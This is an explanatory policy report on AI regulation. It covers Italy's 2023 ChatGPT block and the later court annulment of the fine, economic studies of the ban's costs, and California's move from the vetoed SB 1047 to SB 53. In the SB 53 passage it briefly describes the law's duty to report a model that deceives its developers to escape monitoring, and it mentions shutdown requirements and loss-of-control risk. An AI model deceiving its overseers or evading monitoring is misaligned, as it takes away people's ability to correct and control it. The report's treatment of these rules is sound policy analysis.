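Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably take it up. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the court never showed how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland has no such power, perhaps no authority can punish what OpenAI did around the launch. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may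 have to decide.

Their doubt seems reasonable, because the judgment relies heavily on the 2019 opinion, which the judge herself described as guidance rather than a primary source of law. An Irish decision about the launch period would test whether they are right, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final one. The Garante could still appeal then, and had said that it needed to see the court's reasons first. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that these became available on 28 May.

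### Real concessions and a failed fine

Cross-Border Data Forum's article, published just after the ruling and before the reasons were available, supports both readings of the episode. Its subtitle describes Europe's record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", but the article also credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily.

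The dates support much of this. OpenAI changed its notices, forms and sign-up page within 17 days of receiving the conditions. At the 2024 hearing, it said that the Garante's guidance had helped it improve data protection in its models, and that measures introduced after the intervention had become part of how the company worked. A company hoping for a smaller fine has reason to praise its regulator, but outsiders could check the forms and the age gate. However, users in Italy lost the service for four weeks, and economists have since tried to measure the harm.

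The court annulled only the November 2024 decision, which imposed the fine, and described the proceedings that the Garante opened that January as legitimately begun. Nobody has overturned the emergency order or the nine conditions. Because of the annulment, OpenAI paid nothing and did not have to run the campaign, so the ninth condition was never met to the Garante's satisfaction. The annulment also leaves other developers without a precedent. Cross-Border Data Forum distinguishes between pressure that improves one company's practices and formal enforcement that makes the rules clear to the whole market. Italy's pressure did improve OpenAI's practices, but Italy has lost the formal enforcement for now.

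### What Europe's data regulators took from the case

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB created a taskforce on ChatGPT to coordinate the national investigations. The taskforce's May 2024 report offered only preliminary views because those investigations were still open. It observed that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model, not necessarily to supply facts, but that users would probably take the answers as accurate. It concluded that a company must warn people how unreliable the output can be, and that a warning does not release the company from the GDPR's duty of accuracy. The Garante drew on this report when it classified the problem of false output as unresolved and passed it to Ireland.

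The EDPB went further in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, the first Europe-wide framework on data protection in training and deploying AI models. The Irish authority requested the opinion after a dispute with Meta, which it had persuaded in June 2024 to pause plans to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish authority also went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases, as in the Italian bargain of April 2023, a regulator used a halt, or the threat of one, to obtain changes. But the Irish authority was already the lead regulator for both companies, so they could not have moved the case elsewhere by opening an office in Dublin.

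The Garante had already used its emergency power against a chatbot on 2 February 2023, when it ordered Luka, the American developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The ChatGPT order was the second use of that power within two months. The Garante later blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that block was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the block to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. A regulator can lift a block in exchange for changes only if the company wants to return enough to negotiate, as OpenAI did within four days.

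The Rome judgment could also affect other cases, such as those against DeepSeek. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, the court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other pending one. An emergency block would be less vulnerable, because the judgment confirms that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures.

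The Garante obtained a good deal of information after the block. By November 2023 OpenAI had explained, for example, that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance. The Garante also published its reasons at each stage, which India's ministry had not done. Part of that record is now harder to find because the Garante temporarily removed the decision from its website after the judgment. The page for Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) carries a notice in its place.

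The annulment has not stopped the Garante from fining American AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for poor notices to users, weak age checks, and delays in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. The GDPR requires companies with no establishment in the EU to appoint such a representative, so the Garante probably had a stronger legal basis than it had with OpenAI.

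## What do studies of Italy's month without ChatGPT show about the cost of a sudden ban?

Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT gave economists a rare chance to measure the harm done by a sudden ban. The best estimate for software developers is a loss of a few per cent, though researchers disagree about whether beginners lost or gained. Investors lowered their valuations of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI, and financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. None of the studies measures gains in privacy, so they cannot show whether the block did more good than harm.

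### Why the block worked as an experiment

People who take up a new tool usually differ from people who don't, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. A developer who adopts ChatGPT early may be more motivated, for example, and might have written more code anyway. The block largely avoided this problem by taking ChatGPT away from everyone in Italy at once. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, give two more reasons to treat it as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study almost as if they had. The Garante acted to enforce privacy law, not in response to economic conditions, and it gave no warning, so companies had no time to prepare.

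Comparing Italy before and during the block is still not enough, because Easter fell on 9 April and people work less around a holiday. A difference-in-differences comparison deals with this by using a country without a block to estimate what would have happened in Italy anyway. Suppose the average developer made the following number of code changes in four weeks:

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
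|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| France | 18 | 17 | −1 |

Developers in France made one fewer change even though they still had ChatGPT. Researchers using this method assume that Italy's figure would also have fallen by one, to 19, without the block, so they attribute only the remaining drop of two to it. Some researchers compare ratios instead. Italy's output fell to 85% of its earlier level and France's to about 94%. Dividing 85 by 94 gives about 0.9, a fall of about 10% relative to France.

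Both versions rely on parallel trends, the assumption that output in the two countries would have moved together without the block. Researchers can't check this directly, because they can't observe Italy in April 2023 with ChatGPT available. Instead, they check whether output in the two countries moved together before the block, or repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened to see whether it shows a false effect.

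### Did developers write less code?

The first estimate appeared on 20 April 2023, while ChatGPT was still blocked. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, and reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50% for two business days. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which the 50% drop no longer appeared. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then followed developers for 16 weeks in *Beyond Code* (2025) and found a smaller but longer loss.

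| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, June 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after |
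| Main measure | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user did any productive work on the site that day | Weekly number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes |
| Overall result | Down about 50%, but only for users who listed an employer or other organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Users with newer accounts | No significant change | Up about 10% for two business days | Down 15.2% |

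The 50% refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the block lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. By broader measures, the same users did not produce significantly less. Users without an organisation showed no effect, and the effect on the others had faded by 5 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on each group, and only one of the eight results was significant, so the drop in releases may be partly due to chance.

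The result changed in 2024 mainly because the researchers measured something else. They replaced releases, which are rare, with any productive work, and they stopped separating users by organisation. They also added Spain and two more days on each side. Their first paper had also found no significant fall in the broader measures, so the lack of an overall effect in 2024 contradicts it less than the headline figures suggest. The one loss that remained was that developers in Italy were less likely to close issues, the bug reports and requests that users attach to a project.

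The gain for newer users was real. Kreitmeir and Raschky split the sample by account age and found that users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more active during the block. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. The acceptance result held up after a correction for testing many outcomes, and neither the week before the block nor the week before Easter 2022 showed a similar pattern.

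Their explanation is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code, and beginners could not tell. In a study they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also admit ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, output fell by 15.2% during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. More experienced users' output did not change significantly. The 6.4% fall across all developers is statistically significant, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

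They argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's four days were too short, because developers design, write, test and revise software in longer cycles. But their own estimate for the first week of the block was already a fall of about 8%, the largest of the four weeks, so the length of the study cannot fully explain why the results differ. The papers also use different comparison countries, and a developer can be active on more days while making fewer changes in total. Neither point clearly explains the difference, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each comparison country in turn and when they counted actions instead of active days.

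Bonabi and colleagues used a larger sample over a longer period and matched each country's users on past activity, so their estimate is the better guide to the overall loss. The effect on beginners remains unsettled.

Bonabi and colleagues also looked at learning and collaboration. During the block, developers in Italy took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although this result only just passes a lenient test of significance. Discussion, bug reports and reviews of other people's code did not change significantly during the block, but rose to 9.6% above their pre-block level after ChatGPT returned. The researchers treat this rise as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, which is hard to accept because developers had ChatGPT in both periods being compared. The rise could just as well reflect work developers had put off, or something else in Italy in May.

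### What happened to share prices?

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices, which reflect what investors expect companies to earn. They matched 228 Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. In their main test, firms counted as exposed to AI if they provided information services or professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could do or speed up many tasks. They left out banks and insurers, partly because European financial markets were unstable that spring.

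Exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7% during the block. This figure is the sum of two differences, not the fall in their share prices. In Italy, exposed firms did about 4 percentage points worse than other firms, while elsewhere in Europe they did 4.7 points better over the same weeks. Other ways of identifying exposed firms gave estimates of between 6.8% and 9.2%.

The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. Small firms did 7.1% worse than large ones, and young firms 6.8% worse than old ones. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest the block may have protected large, established companies from smaller rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up. If so, competitors gained some of what exposed firms lost, and multiplying 9% by the value of the exposed firms would overstate the cost to Italy.

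Investors may also have been reacting to more than the temporary loss of ChatGPT. Exposed firms' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after it returned, although a recovery would be expected if the only damage had been four weeks of slower work. Bertomeu and colleagues think the block may have shaken confidence in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because investors were unsure what regulators would do next. Such a loss of confidence would be a cost of regulating without warning, and lifting the block quickly would not necessarily undo it. The researchers also tested whether exposed firms simply react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, these firms did no worse than others.

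### Fewer forecasts, and fewer hotel reviews

Financial analysts allow a closer comparison, because analysts in different countries often follow the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms, and located them by the country codes of their office phone numbers. During the block, analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely than analysts abroad to issue a forecast about the same firm in a given month. A change in the firm's fortunes would have affected both groups, so it cannot easily explain the gap.

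In the later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues add evidence that the developer studies lack. They used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. The negative effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. Forecasts became fewer and less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which usually happens when some traders fear that others know more than they do. The journal article's abstract does not mention the share-price result, so the 9% is best treated as a working-paper estimate.

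There is little evidence outside finance and software. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those of hotels in Germany and France. They found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices. The number of reviews alone cannot show whether travellers lost anything during the ban, because that depends on how informative the missing reviews would have been.

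### How many people got round the block?

Anyone in Italy could bypass the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. In both versions of their study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. None of the GitHub studies identifies which developers bypassed the block. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of the block on developers in Italy, including those who kept using ChatGPT, rather than the effect of losing access to it.

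If many people evaded the block, losing ChatGPT completely would probably have had a larger effect than these studies found. But evasion may also have taken time away from work. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought this was probably why developers' releases fell. If so, the fall is poor evidence of how much ChatGPT helped developers.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large effect from VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have had time to set one up. The result was similar to their main one, but the test is weak because Kreitmeir and Raschky found the jump in searches in those same days. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many company networks prohibit VPNs, so office workers may have found evasion harder than independent programmers did.

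The papers also disagree about whether people could switch to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible in Italy. But according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, both after the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard, so Kreitmeir and Raschky were probably mistaken. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses whether or not Copilot fully supported the programming language.

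The block was meant to protect privacy, but people who evaded it through insecure VPN services may have put theirs at greater risk, as Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) noted in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*. They analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X but did not measure how often this happened. In a sample of 750 posts, they found 14 whose writers reported using a VPN and 17 that explained how to use one to get round the block.

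Bolici and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose from 34% before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% afterwards. They had no comparison country, and a negative post could be a complaint about OpenAI rather than the block. When they read the sample for arguments, they found 100 against the block and 52 in favour. The most common argument in favour was about privacy and data security.

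### The benefits nobody measured

A loss of output alone cannot show that the Garante was wrong to block ChatGPT, because raising output was not its aim. None of these studies counted how many people used OpenAI's new form for objections and deletion requests, or what happened to those requests, which would have been one way to measure the benefits. A fair comparison would also have to separate the benefit of OpenAI's concessions from the harm done by the sudden block, since the Garante might have won some of those concessions by setting a deadline while leaving the service running.

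The studies also provide little evidence about the long run. Bonabi and colleagues' analysis ends four weeks after ChatGPT returned, too early to show whether beginners caught up or whether anyone's career suffered. A permanent ban could have quite different effects. People would have time to find substitutes or learn to work without them, but companies might also move work abroad.

The figures are a poor guide to how much harm a similar block would do now. In April 2023, developers mostly asked ChatGPT for advice or pieces of code. Today's far more capable models can carry out long programming tasks themselves, so losing them suddenly could stop work that no employee was ready to take over. A block on a single company might do less harm than that suggests, because users now have more competing services to switch to. The gain that Kreitmeir and Raschky found for beginners is an even poorer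 guide, because their explanation depends on how often the 2023 version gave wrong answers.

None of this research existed when the Garante acted. It set nine conditions on 11 April 2023, nine days before the first paper was finished, and none of them required OpenAI or anyone else to record the effects of the block. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), an article from Bertomeu's university, reported his criticism that the regulator had acted without consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. A long consultation would have been hard to combine with an emergency order, but the Garante could have used the four weeks of the block to ask companies, schools and developers what they were doing without ChatGPT, and which of them had switched on a VPN.

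## How did California get from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, written by the same state senator, exactly one year later. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. A group of academics that Newsom asked for advice shaped much of the new law, but in the last weeks before passage, legislators removed some of the checks the group had favoured in order to meet opponents' objections.

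### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered fine-tuned, or further trained, versions of these models if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

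The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same would have committed a serious crime. The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

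1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down fully, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. It had to publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
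3. Every year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.
4. After a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, it had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The shutdown duty covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

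AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out the penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed rules.

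### How the bill changed, and who took sides

Early drafts of SB 1047 included a "limited duty exemption," which exempted a developer from many of the bill's duties if it determined in advance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A marked-up draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex shows that legislators relaxed this test, requiring the developer only to "provide reasonable assurance" against such a capability rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of it.

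The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed removing the exemption. Its analysis for legislators, *SB 1047*, also proposed outside audits from 2028 and a power to update the definition of a covered model from 2027. By final passage, the audits were to start in 2026, and the main duty had become "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. So the amendments made some duties easier to meet and others stricter.

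Supporters thought the resulting bill was mild. The blogger thezvi read the whole text and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in *Guide to SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also backed the bill, and called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Much of the technology industry opposed it, according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub.

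### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of Wiener's case but objected to the bill's design. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

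Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This argument fits a law on hiring or credit better than a law on catastrophes. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to summarise emails, and anyone who steals the weights can ignore the developer's intended uses.

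He also argued that rules for a technology "still in its infancy" have to adapt. SB 1047 did provide for this, though the veto message does not mention it. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year by regulation. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, except to adjust for inflation, or replaced computation with another measure. If training became cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen below the minimum, and only a new law could have covered them again.

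Finally, Newsom wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and risk analyses that his own agencies were carrying out. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's rules to be consistent with it. But Newsom had a point about timing, because annual audits would have started in January 2026 and the state had until January 2027 to issue the rules for them. The first auditors might have had no official standard to follow.

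In his veto message, Newsom also warned of lost innovation but did not estimate how much. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

### Are size and cost poor measures of risk?

Good evidence supports Newsom's first objection. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it would generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some of them new. A specialised system like that would have been far below SB 1047's thresholds.

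*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by advisers whom Newsom later appointed, added other reasons. It observes that the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Developers were also improving their models by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't count. Training computation also doesn't measure how many people use a model, or for what.

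But the veto message left out an advantage of computation, which is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A developer can test a model's capabilities only after training and learn its effects on society only after release. Several of SB 1047's duties, such as protecting the model against theft, began before training, so a developer could not have waited for tests of the finished model to find out whether they applied. Outside data centre operators can also check how much computation a developer has used. The $100 million test was harder for outsiders to check because it depended on the developer's own assessment of the cost.

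Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training computation alone, and that it may work best as an easily applied first filter to identify models for closer review. They cite the EU's AI Act as a more flexible design. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it also lets the regulator consider other measures, such as the number of users, and lets a scientific panel alert the regulator to risky models below that threshold.

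Newsom's objection is therefore a good reason to add a second test, but a weaker reason to veto the bill, because the veto left the large models uncovered too. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The working group

In September 2024, Newsom asked three people to prepare a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty other scholars from the same three institutions contributed research, writing and advice. The outside experts who reviewed the first draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047.

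For the state of the technology, the group relied mainly on an international scientific report led by Bengio, adding more recent test results from AI companies but running no experiments of its own. It also drew lessons from other industries. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on the harm their products did, and energy companies had withheld much of what they knew about climate change. The group took these cases as reasons to require disclosure and independent checks, while stressing that AI companies' motives need not be the same. It used pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that had not ruined an industry.

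The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil-society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily. Others doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI, or noted that there were no agreed standards for outside evaluations. Some called computing thresholds necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group then strengthened its criticism of relying on computation alone, added a discussion of free-speech limits on forced disclosure, and advised that incident reporting should start with a narrow definition so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones.

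The final report, dated 17 June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill. It calls its approach "trust but verify" and makes four main recommendations:

- **Disclosure.** Developers should publish more about their data, safety and security practices, testing, and effects on society. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%, and for openness about effects on society 15%.
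- **Outside scrutiny.** The law should protect independent researchers who test models, and employees who report dangers.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report harmful events, and users should be able to.
- **Thresholds that can change.** Lawmakers should be able to update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measure itself.

The report also describes developments since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Bommasani and colleagues judged that the evidence for both weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft.

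### Late changes to SB 53

Wiener's new bill went through at least two quite different versions that summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from 16 July, describes a bill that would require yearly outside audits from 2030, protect contractors who report dangers, and let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. To spare start-ups, the committee proposed limiting the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

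By September, legislators had removed or weakened most of those provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from 11 September, states that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits and the protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One change broadened the bill. In July, a catastrophe meant death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the final text lowered the number of people to 50.

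Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. CalChamber and two technology trade groups remained opposed unless legislators amended it further. They accurately quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size, and argued that SB 53 should also cover risky models from small developers. But the trade groups also wanted lower penalties and time to correct violations, and large companies have an obvious interest in seeing smaller rivals under the same rules.

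The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What California kept, dropped and added

The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The last column gives the source of each change where the committee's analyses, the veto message or the working group's report suggest one.

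| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations | Computing threshold kept, despite the veto message |
| Developers covered | Any developer of such a model | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Added to spare start-ups, raised in bargaining; the report had advised against such tests |
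| Safety protocol | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care | Must describe the developer's own approach, which it then has to follow | Kept in a looser form; the committee cites the report's focus on transparency |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Dropped | No specific reason recorded |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped | The July version required only disclosure; the final text does not mention it |
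| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped; developers describe how they use outside assessors | Bargaining, against the thrust of the report |
| Report on each new model | Compliance statement to the Attorney General | Public transparency report | Added, in line with the report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept with a longer deadline; the public can now report too, as the report advised |
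| Protection for people who report dangers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Narrowed, partly in bargaining |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation costs, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | Bargaining |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped | No specific reason recorded |
| Updating the definitions | Yearly regulations | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | Bargaining |
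| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | Not addressed | Overridden if adopted since 1 January 2025 | Added in bargaining |

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that leading developers had already made voluntarily. The law does not require a particular level of safety, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

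Smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue therefore must report an incident but faces no civil penalty under that section if it doesn't.

The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft has to result in death or injury first. The working group's report gives this change some support, since it recommended starting with a narrow definition. But the state might not hear of a stolen model until someone has used it to hurt people, and by then a warning is much less useful. SB 53 does require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring,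 even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

California shows the first sign of learning, new information, more clearly than India did with its permit. The second sign, a change in the direction the information supported, is harder to judge. The evidence of danger had grown since the veto, which on its own would have supported a stricter law than SB 1047, but SB 53 is much lighter. The report's other main finding was that developers knew far more about their models than the government did. That finding supports a law built on disclosure but not the removal of audits, because the report had argued for independent checks so that the public would not have to take a company's word for its own safety.

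California's written record is better than India's. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature credits the working group by name. It also concedes Newsom's point about small models, stating that these may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New legislators can therefore learn from the statute itself what was knowingly left out.

### Definitions that a department reviews but cannot change

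SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency change the computing thresholds by regulation, with the board's approval. The July version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, who could have redefined "large developer" every year from 2027. The Attorney General could not have expanded the definition to include poorly resourced developers or those far behind the frontier, even if they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal for those developers.

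The final law removes the power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to review three definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature:

- "frontier model", now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- "frontier developer", now anyone who has trained such a model or started to
- "large frontier developer", now a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year

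The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These three considerations are among the clearest signs of the report's influence on the law, because they closely match the working group's criteria for choosing a threshold and were not in SB 1047's instructions to its agency.

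They also help explain the appeal of the revenue test. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and the figure is fairly simple to check, but it is a very weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

The department can recommend replacing computation with a measure of what models can do, a change SB 1047's agency could not have made by regulation. But the recommendation takes effect only if legislators pass another law, which is slower than changing a regulation. Opponents who persuaded the legislature to narrow SB 53 in 2025 could again resist any recommendation that widened it.

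### How the model spread to other states and to Congress

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California finished SB 53. As passed, the RAISE Act also required safety frameworks and incident reports, but it was stricter than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It did not provide for a regular review of its definitions.

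California's influence shows mainly in the later amendments to New York's RAISE Act, which brought it close to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to them. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. They also provided for an oversight office, which SB 53 does not have, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

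By mid-2025, Illinois legislators were considering frontier-model rules that combined published safety protocols with the yearly outside audits that California dropped. Illinois's SB 315 deals with the same subject.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, takes the debate to Congress. It has no legal force, but a federal statute could change SB 53 considerably, because SB 53 defers to federal law in several ways. It does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may let developers follow federal reporting rules instead if these are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The state's Department of Technology must also align the definitions it recommends with any federal ones, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

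## Why were Colorado's and the EU's broad AI laws cut back or postponed before they applied?

In May 2026, about seven weeks before its AI Act was due to apply, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law. Companies must still tell people about automated decisions, but they no longer have a special duty to prevent discriminatory ones. The EU kept almost all its duties for high-risk systems but postponed them by 12 to 16 months, mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were expected to follow. Both governments had good evidence that companies and regulators needed more time, but this explains only part of the length of the EU's delay and much less of what Colorado removed.

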